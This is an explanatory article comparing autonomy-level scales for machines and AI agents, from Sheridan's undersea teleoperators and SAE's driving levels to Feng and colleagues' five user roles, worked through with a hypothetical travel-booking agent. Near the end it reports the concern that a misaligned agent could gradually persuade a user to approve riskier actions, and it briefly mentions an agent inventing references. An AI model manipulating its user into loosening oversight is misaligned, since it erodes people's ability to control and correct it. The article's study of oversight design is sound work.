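# Levels of autonomy for AI agents: how they are defined and why the definitions disagree

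## What an autonomy level is meant to say

An autonomy level is a label, usually a number from 0 to 5, for how far an AI system acts without a person. Engineers first used such levels for aircraft controls, surgical robots and cars. The best-known scale is the one for cars published by SAE, an engineering society. Researchers have since written many scales for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The same agent can get different levels on two of these scales, largely because their designers set out to measure different things.

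### Agents and their levels

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's depends on whether a language model directs its own steps and tool use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its products, defines an agent more simply, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. These definitions share enough to support a working definition of an AI agent as an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools or otherwise acting on its surroundings. A program that finds a restaurant, checks the diary and books the table is an agent by this definition, but a chatbot that only recommends a restaurant is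 not.

"Agentic AI" often appears alongside "AI agent" but usually means something larger. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, reserves the term for several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it over long periods.

The OECD's framework for classifying AI systems (2022) defines a system's autonomy level as the degree to which it can act without human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's level as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user. These definitions differ because Feng and colleagues use "user" to mean whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. For example, a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent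 is the specialist's user. An agent could therefore rank low on their scale because it consults its user at every step, even if no person is involved.

Three neighbouring ideas need keeping apart from autonomy.

Automation means that a machine does work a person would otherwise do, and it can be rigid. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who calls a robot arm that paints cars automatic because it follows a fixed sequence. He calls a machine "autonomous" only if it adjusts to open, unstructured surroundings.

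Capability is what a system can do. Feng and colleagues point out that a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised all day.

Authority is what a system may do without a new human decision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent to an employee who could do a job well alone but still has to get it approved.

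*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, not independent will. Similarly, a high level on any of these autonomy scales implies nothing about what the software wants, if it wants anything.

### Who uses the levels

Designers use autonomy levels to decide how much to leave to the software. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a deliberate choice by the developer. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that helps write a research report, keeping the model, tools and request fixed while varying the user's role. In the least autonomous version, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries. In the most autonomous version, the agent delivers the finished report, and the user's only control is an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body test agents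 and certify the highest level at which each may operate. Professions have begun to define their own levels. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes three for medical agents, and at the lowest a clinician confirms every decision.

Risk managers use levels to approve deployments. Zheng and colleagues work at the oil company ExxonMobil, which had reviewed AI projects for two years using risk questionnaires and trained advisors. They found that this process worked well for traditional machine learning and generative AI but needed updating for agents. Because the reviewers include lawyers and risk staff as well as engineers, Zheng and colleagues wanted few levels with plain meanings. They also wanted different reviewers to reach the same verdict on similar systems, which is important if the verdict decides whether a system goes live.

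The OECD framework is for regulators and policymakers. It flags highly autonomous systems as a concern when they run critical functions or put human rights at risk. Official guidance can also address autonomy without numbered levels. According to the trade outlet FutureCIO, Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI advises organisations to limit their agents' autonomy and access to tools, and to require human approval at set checkpoints.

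Courts might use an agent's autonomy level to help divide responsibility for damage between the people who built the agent and the people who set it running. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists liability among its reasons for measuring autonomy, but does not cite a judge who has relied on such a measure.

Researchers use levels to compare systems, but the same degree of autonomy can have different numbers on different scales. Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents, and one of their conditions for including an agent was a minimum level of autonomy. The agent had to be able to perform most tasks independently while still relying on a person for critical decisions. They took that description from level 3 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale and equated it with level 2 of Feng and colleagues' five-level scale.

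Other researchers classify incidents by autonomy level, as two coders did with 695 incidents for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). The coders wanted to make finer distinctions, such as whether a person had to approve the action or whether the agent was running in the background, but incident reports rarely record these details consistently. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) codes the authority that the agent exercised in the event, not the maximum that the vendor advertises. In one of its worked cases, a coding agent from the company Replit issued several consequential commands without approval for each, though within a task that its user had delegated. The registry labels this "semi-autonomous". For platforms on which customers build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues instead described the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. A level can thus describe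 the most a product can do or what it did in one incident, and a reader who sees only the number can't tell which.

Levels are also used in surveys. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), researchers asked software developers how much AI autonomy they would accept in different parts of their work. On a five-level scale, they separately analysed the step from 2 to 3, where the AI begins to act, and the step from 3 to 4, where it begins to decide.

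### In, on and out of the loop

Much of this writing leans on an older vocabulary. The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out, and the question is where the person stands. The OECD, which traces its version to aviation research from the 1980s, distinguishes four arrangements:

- With human support only, the system recommends and cannot act on its recommendations.
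- With a human in the loop, the system acts if the person agrees.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts unless the person vetoes.
- With the human out of the loop, the system acts without any human involvement.

If the person does nothing, an agent with a human "in the loop" does not act, while an agent with a human "on the loop" goes ahead.

Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, used the same three "loop" phrases for weapons in 2012. An in-the-loop weapon delivers force only with a human command, an on-the-loop weapon has an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. These definitions nearly match the OECD's, but a person can give a command unprompted, whereas they can only agree to something the system has already proposed.

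The weapons debate also showed that the term "on the loop" can describe a person who supervises in name only. Human Rights Watch discusses the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to the military analyst Peter Singer, its operator has about half a second to override it, and few are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Human Rights Watch therefore extended the term "fully autonomous weapon" to any weapon whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. The US Department of Defense's directive, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted, included supervised weapons in the term "autonomous weapon system", however good the supervision. A weapon with an attentive operator and a working override was therefore autonomous under the directive but not fully autonomous under Human Rights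 Watch's definition.

Software has a milder form of the same problem. Cihon and colleagues examined AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for building agents, in which a developer sets how often the agent asks for human input: always, never, or only when it is about to finish. If the developer chooses "always" but also switches on an automatic reply, the agent asks, waits a while, and carries on if nobody answers. The person then has something closer to a veto. Cihon and colleagues were also unsure how to rank two agents that both have a human in the loop, one that waits for approval after every mouse click and one that waits only after it has tried several ways of finding information. They suggested that the ranking might depend on which kinds of action need approval.

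A person's role can also change while they use the same product. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn that off. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that many had changed how they supervised the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In the older vocabulary, they had moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

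### Three bookings

For example, a woman might set up a travel agent program in March and tell it to keep her trips on schedule and to spend up to $300 without asking her.

**Action A.** In June, at 2 a.m., an airline cancels one of her flights. The agent notices, picks a $240 replacement, pays for it and tells her.

**Action B.** A month later she needs another replacement, and the only one costs $420. The agent proposes it, and she taps "approve" without seeing any alternatives.

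**Action C.** On another day she types "book the 9:40", and the agent books it.

Which of these did the system do on its own?

Most people would probably name A first as the case where the agent acted on its own, because nobody was asking for anything at 2 a.m. and the money had gone by the time she read the message. But she could just as truthfully tell a colleague "I have it set up to rebook me", which makes the booking sound like her decision, made in March and carried out in June. In B, there would have been no ticket if she hadn't tapped yes. However, the agent spotted the problem, found the flight and showed her a single option, so people could argue about whether her tap was a decision or a formality. In C, the agent seems simply to have obeyed her, but once she had picked a departure time it did the rest on its own, as a washing machine does after somebody presses the button.

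"On its own" has four ordinary meanings here, and each gives a different answer. If it means without any permission from her, the software made none of the three bookings on its own. If it means without her approving that particular purchase, it made only A on its own. If it means without her raising the matter that day, it made A and B, and if it means without her doing the work of booking, it made all three. Knowing more about the software would not help, because the same program, with the same abilities and the same instructions from March, made all three bookings.

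Autonomy scales differ in what their levels describe. One family of scales, led by the driving levels, is based on who decides, who acts and who must take over when the system reaches its limits. Feng and colleagues define levels by what the user still does, from operating the agent to only observing it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose scale Lassiter and Bent reproduce, define them by what the agent can do unaided, from a single automated task to every task. For Zheng and colleagues, the level that should govern a deployment is what the organisation allows the agent to do, even if it could do more. Jego (2026), who surveyed eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, argues in *Mind the Gap* that it is a mistake to treat autonomy as something a single number can express.

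## Levels by who decides, who acts and who takes over

The oldest autonomy levels describe how a person and a machine divide a job between them. Before these levels existed, engineers mostly tried to give each task to whichever of the two did it better. The best-known guide, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951, lists improvisation and judgement as human strengths, and speed, repetition and force as machine strengths. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, explains why a fixed allocation works badly. People get tired, and the best division can change during the job, but a fixed allocation can't change with it. Airline pilots, for example, usually control both course and height themselves during take-off. They may leave height to the automation in the climb, often hand over both while cruising, and may take one back for the landing.

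Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer behind much of this work, argues for considering the person and the machine together in a text on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES). He holds that some combination of people and machines works better than either alone, usually with the person as supervisor. Supervising, as he describes it, means planning the work, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing faults, intervening and learning from experience. If he is right, a description of the machine alone leaves out much of what determines how well the job goes. Levels of this kind record whether the operator has to choose, approve, watch or do nothing, which anyone staffing a control room needs to know. They are also fairly easy to check from outside, by leaving a proposal unanswered and seeing whether the machine goes ahead.

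### Ten levels for undersea machines

Most later scales derive from the one in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls from a distance, here to search the seabed and recover objects. Divers were reaching their depth limits, and nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do such work alone, so the practical option was to add a modest amount of computing to a remote-controlled arm.

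An experimental arm at MIT from the same period illustrates what that meant. The operator recorded a few positions and stored them as a program for taking a nut off a bolt. When the operator pressed a button, the arm gripped the nut, turned it, pulled, and measured the resistance. Strong resistance meant that the nut was still on, so the arm went back and turned it again. Once the nut came free, the operator had control again. The operator chose the job and when to start it, and the computer worked out how many turns it took.

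Sheridan and Verplank built their ten levels by assigning a few verbs to either the person or the computer. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, list these verbs as "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells". The levels in the 1978 version are roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
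|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the job after the hand-over | Does everything up to the hand-over |
| 2 | Works out the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Works out the options and suggests one | Can ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Carries it out or doesn't |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action, announces it and carries it out unless the person objects | Has time to stop it |
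| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports it | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports it on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report it | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Decides whether the job needs doing, does it, and decides whether to report it | May never hear of it |

For software agents, levels 5 to 7 matter most. Level 5 puts the person in the loop, and level 6 puts them on the loop, with a limited time to veto an action before the system takes it. At level 7 the system informs the person only after it has acted, so their silence makes no difference. Levels 6 and 7 therefore differ only if the person can really use the time to veto, and someone who is asleep or looking elsewhere gets the same result at both.

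The requirement at level 6 has weakened since 1978, when the computer had to inform the person in "plenty of time" to stop the action. Sheridan's simplified version of 1992, which Inagaki reprints and later writers mostly follow, gives the person only "a restricted time to veto". The C-RAM gun, which allows half a second for an override, would meet the later condition but not the 1978 one.

*Plan or not* (2014) describes an experiment with a search-and-rescue robot that shows how similar waiting and going ahead can look to a human partner. After each action, the robot beeped and gave its partner ten seconds to choose the next one from a list. One version had planning software that highlighted an action, which the robot carried out if the partner didn't respond in time. The version without a planner kept waiting. Both used the same beep and nearly the same screen, but only the version with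 the planner would move on if the partner was briefly inattentive.

Sheridan's 1992 version also changed the bottom of the scale. Its level 1 is a person working with no help from the computer. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the original's lowest level as a person doing everything up to the point where the computer takes over to carry out the decision. The version in PetroWiki, an oil engineers' encyclopedia, likewise leaves "actual operation" to the machine. This difference determines whether the scale covers an ordinary command. When the woman with the travel agent program typed "book the 9:40", she chose the flight and the agent booked it. That is level 1 in the 1978 version, but it has no level in the 1992 version. The computer helped, which rules out level 1, and it suggested no options, which rules out the next few levels.

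Her other two bookings are somewhat easier to place. The $420 flight that she approved with a tap is level 5. The $240 flight that the agent bought at 2 a.m. looks like level 7, since the agent went ahead and then told her. But the agent had also decided, unprompted, that there was a job to do, and in the original wording only level 10 mentions a computer that decides this. Sheridan and Verplank put that decision at the same end of the scale as the freedom to keep quiet about the job, whereas this agent made the decision and still told her.

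Designers still use these steps. *ARYA* (2026), which describes an AI system of that name, sets out six levels. The first five are manual work, proposing actions, acting after approval, acting with notice to a human, and acting freely within constraints. No level lets a person veto an announced action, so a customer who moves up one level from approval loses any say before the system acts. The sixth level lets the system modify its own architecture, subject to formal proofs and a safety check. Self-modification is a different task from the work at the lower levels and has little to do with who approves the system's actions.

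### A level for each stage of the work

Sheridan himself moved away from the single scale. In 2000, he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens argued that designers should set a separate level for each of four kinds of work: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. For example, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, has very different levels across the four.

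**Acquiring information.** TCAS continually queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. The pilot doesn't have to start this, so the stage is close to fully automatic.

The computer analyses the replies to work out whether another aircraft is on course to come too close, and how soon. This analysis is also close to fully automatic.

If a collision threatens, TCAS selects one manoeuvre and announces it, for example "climb, climb, climb". The pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but they can disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. Inagaki puts this decision stage at level 4.

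**Acting.** The TCAS that Inagaki describes is not connected to the aircraft's controls, so the pilots fly the manoeuvre. He puts this at level 4 as well.

Any single number for TCAS would be wrong for at least half of it. Airbus later gave some of its airliners an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre, which makes the level of the last stage much higher but doesn't change the first two.

TCAS also detects danger, warns the pilots and recommends a response without being asked. It still ranks low on deciding and acting because the pilots can ignore it and they operate the controls. This view of autonomy gives much less weight to who initiates an action than to who can stop it and who carries it out.

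Separate levels also make it easier to see how much control a person's approval gives them. Inagaki describes an engine that catches fire during take-off. The sensors detect the fire, but the aircraft delays the fire bell until it has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the crew commits to taking off. The delay is justified because the pilots should be concentrating on flying at that moment. They still make every decision, but only about what they have been told. The woman who tapped "approve" on the $420 flight was in a similar position.

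Low levels of autonomy can also be unsafe. In 1995 a Boeing 757 was approaching high ground near Cali, Colombia, when its ground-proximity warning went off. The pilots began to climb at once but did not retract the speed brakes, which they had extended earlier to descend, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism for retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together. The mechanism would act without an order from the pilots, but it would help them do what they were plainly trying to do.

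Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers choosing among the many combinations to look first at how a given level affects the person (workload, awareness of the situation, overtrust, loss of skill), and then at how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. They gave no formula for making the choice.

### What happens to the person

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how well people keep track of complex situations, focused on how automation affects the person using it. She and Esin Kiris tested people who planned routes with the help of an expert system. When the system failed, those who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide on their own. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) adapted Endsley and Kiris's five levels for their survey of software developers, *You Shall Not Pass!*

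| Level | The person | The AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Decides and acts | Has no role |
| 2. Decision support | Decides and acts | Suggests |
| 3. Consensual | Decides, and can also act | Acts, but the result needs the person's sign-off |
| 4. Monitored | Can veto | Decides and acts |
| 5. Full automation | Has little or no part | Decides and acts |

Choudhuri and colleagues preferred this to the four-stage scheme because one number per task let them compare very different tasks. Their results give some support to the idea that acting and deciding are separate things to hand over. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on their behalf, while those who saw a task as part of who they were as developers were less willing to let it decide. Some developers wrote that AI should do a task without mentioning approval or a veto, so the researchers gave those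 answers an in-between label, "L3–L4".

A later scale by Endsley and David Kaber has ten levels and four functions: monitoring the system, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. In the table, P stands for the person, C for the computer, and "both" for shared work.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | P | P | P | P |
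| 2. Action support | both | P | P | both |
| 3. Batch processing | both | P | P | C |
| 4. Shared control | both | both | P | both |
| 5. Decision support | both | both | P | C |
| 6. Blended decision making | both | both | both | C |
| 7. Rigid system | both | C | P | C |
| 8. Automated decision making | both | both | C | C |
| 9. Supervisory control | both | C | C | C |
| 10. Full automation | C | C | C | C |

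A higher level means more automation overall, but in each of the last three columns the computer's share falls at some point as the level rises. For example, the computer implements alone at level 3 but shares the work at level 4, and the person shares the choice at level 6 but selects alone at level 7.

Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels on thirty students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes as they drifted towards the centre of a screen. The boxes came too fast for anyone to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. They eliminated the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer generated strategies jointly. Whether the person or the computer made the selection had no significant effect. This is a minor problem for any scale that defines autonomy mainly by who makes the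 choice, though thirty students playing a simple game are thin evidence about refineries or cockpits.

The experiment included sudden failures, during which the students had to work by hand for a minute. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber's fuller account of this line of work, reports that automating the implementation helped most while everything worked but hurt recovery after a failure. Kaber and Endsley describe a similar problem in aviation. An engine on a Boeing 747 lost power gradually, and the autopilot compensated with the rudder so well that the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific. The crew regained control seconds before it would have hit the water.

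With three scales on the table, the travel agent's bookings can get three sets of numbers. The nearest fits are these.

| Booking | Sheridan and Verplank (1978) | Endsley and Kaber | Endsley and Kiris |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bought at 2 a.m., then reported | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| B: proposed by the agent, approved with a tap | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| C: ordered with "book the 9:40" | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Booking A is at the top of Endsley and Kaber's scale because only the agent was monitoring at 2 a.m. It is only at level 7 on the 1978 scale because the agent reported what it had done. Bookings B and C have the same level on the five-level scale because in both the woman decided and the agent acted, and the scale does not record who raised the matter.

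In 2021, Monika Simmler and Ruth Frischknecht tried to separate the person's role from the machine's own properties. They used five levels of automation for the first and five levels of "technical autonomy" for the second. Cihon and colleagues cite their work as an example of levels by human oversight, with the person in, on or off the loop, but that covers only the automation axis. The car-painting robot arm that Noel Sharkey calls automatic would rank high for automation and low for technical autonomy.

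### The driving levels

SAE's standard for cars, J3016, centres on who has to take over when the machine reaches its limits. That question was central to the near-loss of the 747, but the older scales give it little attention. SAE first published the standard in 2014 and revised it in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The standard defines its levels with three ideas.

The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include deciding where to go or when.

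The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which the maker designed a feature, such as motorways in daylight below a certain speed.

The *fallback* is what has to happen if the system fails or the car is about to leave that domain. Either a person resumes driving, or someone or something brings the car to a reasonably safe stop.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Where it works |
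|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver and system: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4. High automation | System | System | System | Limited |
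| 5. Full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could reasonably drive |

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most to the person in the driver's seat. At level 2 the car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but SAE still considers the person to be driving, and they must watch the road the whole time. At level 3 they may look away, but must take over when the system signals them to.

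That step does not depend on who starts a manoeuvre. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" changes lanes, makes turns and takes exits without prompting from the driver, but Tesla classes it as level 2 because the driver has to supervise. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which went on sale in Germany in 2022, was level 3 even though it took less initiative and only followed the traffic in its own lane on suitable stretches of motorway. Automatic emergency braking is a more extreme case. The car detects an obstacle and brakes hard without anyone's approval, which would be around level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Under SAE's definitions, a car with this feature can still be level 0, because a momentary intervention does not take over any part of the driving task on a sustained basis.

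Drawing the line this way is useful because each level assigns the job of monitoring the road to either the driver or the car. This reduces the danger that the driver will rely on the car to monitor the road when its designers assumed the driver would do it. Some critics, however, think the levels themselves have confused drivers.

Level 3 is the weak point because it makes the person stand by for a system that needs no help most of the time, and Kaber and Endsley's review of accidents and experiments suggests that people are bad at this. Researchers on an EU-funded project about handing control back to drivers told Robohub, a robotics news site, that they were close to concluding that the technology must always be ready to cope if the driver doesn't respond. One of them, Riender Happee, suggested that a car could track the driver's eyes and stop in the safety lane if the driver was in no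 state to drive. A car that can always do this hardly needs the person as its fallback, so it comes close to meeting the definition of level 4.

SAE discourages the term "autonomous" in J3016 and uses "driving automation" instead, partly because people use "autonomous" to mean so many different things. Levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars, so the same car can have level 1 cruise control and a level 4 self-parking system.

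### Who says which level it is

An SAE level describes what the maker designed the feature to do, and so what role the maker expects the user to play. SAE does not set a test that a car must pass to earn a level, because no set of road tests could prove that a system never needs a person. A car that has driven perfectly for a month may still need a driver in a rare case. A prototype's level is based on the design of the intended product, even if a test driver watches the road throughout the trials.

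That rule led to a long argument about Tesla. California required companies testing vehicles at level 3 or above on public roads to get a permit and report on their testing. In late 2020 Tesla gave some customers a trial version of software that could drive on city streets. Its lawyers wrote to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that the feature was level 2 and that Tesla expected the final release to be level 2 as well. In the same period its chief executive, Elon Musk, said publicly that he was confident of giving customers full autonomy the following year. According to the department's notes of a call in March 2021, a Tesla engineer told officials that Musk's public statements did not match the engineering reality.

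The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman argued in 2022 that the trial version was a level 4 prototype, because Tesla was developing a car that would drive itself and the customers behind the wheel were in effect its test drivers. Tesla said it was building a driver-assistance feature, and that the driver's supervision was part of the finished design. The two sides could agree on how the car behaved and still place it two levels apart, because they disagreed about what Tesla was trying to build.

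In June 2025 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in cars with nobody in the driving seat and an employee in the passenger seat. It went on selling closely related software to private owners on condition that they watch the road. The level in each case depends on the role Tesla assigns to the human, not on the software alone.

A rule based on design intent appeals to companies that would rather not have a high level, but it can also be defended. If observers assigned levels by watching what people do, a driver who fell asleep in a level 2 car would turn it into a level 4 car, which is absurd and would excuse the driver. The Tesla case shows that somebody has to establish the intent, and a company's lawyers, engineers and chief executive may describe it differently.

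### Robots in the operating theatre

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues borrowed the numbers 0 to 5 for medical robots in 2017 but changed their meanings. At level 0 the robot only follows the surgeon's movements. At level 1 it offers some guidance while the surgeon keeps continuous control. At level 2 it performs a specific task, such as sewing a row of stitches, after the surgeon starts it. At level 3 it proposes strategies, and the surgeon selects or approves one. At level 4 it makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and at level 5 it would perform a whole operation alone.

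Both scales call level 3 "conditional" autonomy, but the term means nearly opposite things for the person involved. The user of a level 3 car may stop paying attention until the car signals them to take over, while a surgeon using a level 3 robot has to study and approve a plan. Yang and colleagues also include the human starting the task in their definition of level 2, which SAE doesn't do at any level. A hospital that used the driving definitions to interpret the surgical levels would seriously misunderstand the surgeon's duties.

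### From cars and cockpits to software

The distinction between approving an action, vetoing it and hearing about it afterwards applies almost unchanged to software agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives companies a table for scoring their agents, in which the three grades of autonomy correspond to a person in, on and out of the loop. Waiting for approval is often easier here than in a cockpit. Pilots have five seconds to respond to TCAS, whereas an agent that has drafted a contract can usually wait a few days. Some actions are more urgent, such as booking a cheap flight that may sell out.

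The question of fallback also applies to agents, but they often have no equivalent of a car pulling over. An agent that stops halfway may have cancelled the old ticket without buying the new one, in which case stopping causes the harm. It is also hard to find out what an agent will do when it fails. Cihon and colleagues scored agents by reading the code that connects the language model to its tools, and they left out fallback because it depends on the model and its deployment.

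The comparison with cars fails most clearly for the operating domain. A car's designers can list the roads, speeds and weather it is designed for. Of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues examined, eight could write and run their own code, which allows more or less any action that software can perform. Seven ran in the least restricted kind of environment, with access to both the internet and the computer they were on. Developers can restrict an agent by running it in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer. But in the toolkit behind these applications, the container allows internet access by default, so it protects the developer's machine but not other people's.

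The top of the driving scale also ties breadth to independence, since only a level 5 car can drive itself anywhere. The two don't go together this way for agents. A coding agent that asks permission before every command may work on any program in any language, so it is supervised like a level 2 car but has something like the reach of level 5. Liu and colleagues deal with this by scoring reach separately. Autonomy is one of their twelve rows, and others cover the systems an agent can get into, the actions it may take and whether anyone can undo them. An agent with the top score in any row counts as high risk, even if it needs approval for every action.

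SAE's levels leave out the decisions about where the car goes and when it sets off. At every level, even 5, someone other than the driving system makes them. The woman who told her agent in March to keep her trips on schedule did not make the equivalent decisions herself. She left the agent to notice which trip was in trouble and to decide that a new flight was the remedy, and no driving level covers either of those choices.

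## Levels by the role left to the user

The driving levels assume a person in the driver's seat with a known role. Users of software agents have no such fixed role. They might work alongside the agent all afternoon, or leave it alone and come back the next day for the result. Feng and colleagues therefore define their five levels by the user's role when interacting with the agent, from the operator, who directs all the work, to the observer, who can only watch it.

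They argue that the developer can choose this role independently of the agent's capability and environment, so they keep their imaginary research agent the same at every level. Its model can operate a computer through the screen, its tools let it browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares the user's computer. The user always asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

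### The five roles

Each role requires certain controls. The example systems are from June 2025, and some have changed since.

| Level and user's role | Controls the design must include | Example systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user manages the planning; the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | ChatGPT Canvas, Microsoft Copilot, IdeaSynth |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent can hand control to each other; both can see the progress | OpenAI's Operator, Cocoa, Co-Gym |
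| 3. Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback as well as simple approvals | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks before consequential actions; the user can set the conditions for asking | SWE-agent, Manus, Devin |
| 5. Observer | The user has an emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

At level 1, the user decides to look for reports first and data later, and the agent helps with whatever the user is doing. It can make suggestions unprompted, but it doesn't act on them until the user agrees. Feng and colleagues think this suits high-stakes expert work and people learning a skill.

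At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. In the example, the user gives the agent the reports to read and does the data analysis themselves. When the agent reaches a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its share of the work. The user and agent communicate more at level 2 than at any other level, even level 1, so the scale doesn't simply measure how often the agent needs the user.

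A level 3 user may have no way to take over. They can pause the agent, comment on its findings and ask for changes, but the agent makes the changes. For example, if the user wants to see the research questions before any data analysis, the agent drops the analysis from its plan.

A level 4 agent displays its plan without asking for comments. It turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential. The difference from level 3 can be small. For example, before writing a final report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants the report to look like, while a level 4 agent would choose a short document with bullet points and ask the user to confirm.

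At level 5, the user can only read the activity logs and switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound when nobody corrects them. They suggest that such agents may be justified in sealed-off environments, or where the material is so complex that a user would only introduce mistakes.

The travel agent program fits level 4 best, because the woman's $300 limit determines when it needs her approval. As intended, the program bought the $240 flight and asked her about the $420 one. The older scales put these two bookings at different levels, but this scale puts them at the same level because it describes the standing arrangement between user and agent. Her order to "book the 9:40", taken alone, looks more like level 1.

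### Questions the scale leaves open

Feng and colleagues list unsolved design problems at every level. A level 1 agent has to recognize matters of preference, such as which data source to trust, because it should leave them to the user. At level 2, they ask how the user and agent can hand work to each other smoothly. A level 3 agent has to judge when to consult the user and which questions that user is well placed to answer. At level 5, they ask what monitoring tools the user needs and what should happen after someone uses the off-switch.

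The problems at level 4 seem the most serious, because the user's control depends on the agent asking at the right moment. An agent told to seek approval before any consequential action can still fail to recognise one. For example, deleting a file may be trivial or disastrous depending on the folder.

Users can also lose interest and approve actions they would have refused if they were paying attention. Feng and colleagues add that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, might exploit this by gradually persuading the user to approve riskier actions. They offer no solution to either problem.

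*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), which is about agents in regulated settings such as public offices, offers a partial answer to the first problem. It distinguishes two kinds of pause. A checkpoint stops the work at a predetermined step, whatever the agent has produced, so nobody has to rely on the agent to recognise that the step matters. In an escalation, the agent itself decides to stop, for example because its confidence is low or its inputs contradict each other. Checkpoints only work for steps that somebody identified in advance. They also require approval every time, which could make careless approval more likely.

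### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would set a maximum autonomy level for a particular combination of model, prompts, tools, and environment. Possible issuers include companies, government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates AI models.

The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. This resembles a safety case, in which a developer argues from evidence that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would run private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

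Certificates could help people choose agents for a team. Agents in a team made up entirely of level 1 agents all wait for instructions, while those in a team made up entirely of level 5 agents may communicate so little that people find the team hard to steer or debug. Certificates could also guide safety testing, which would focus on long-term planning for agents at levels 4 and 5 and on how agents seek feedback at levels 2 and 3.

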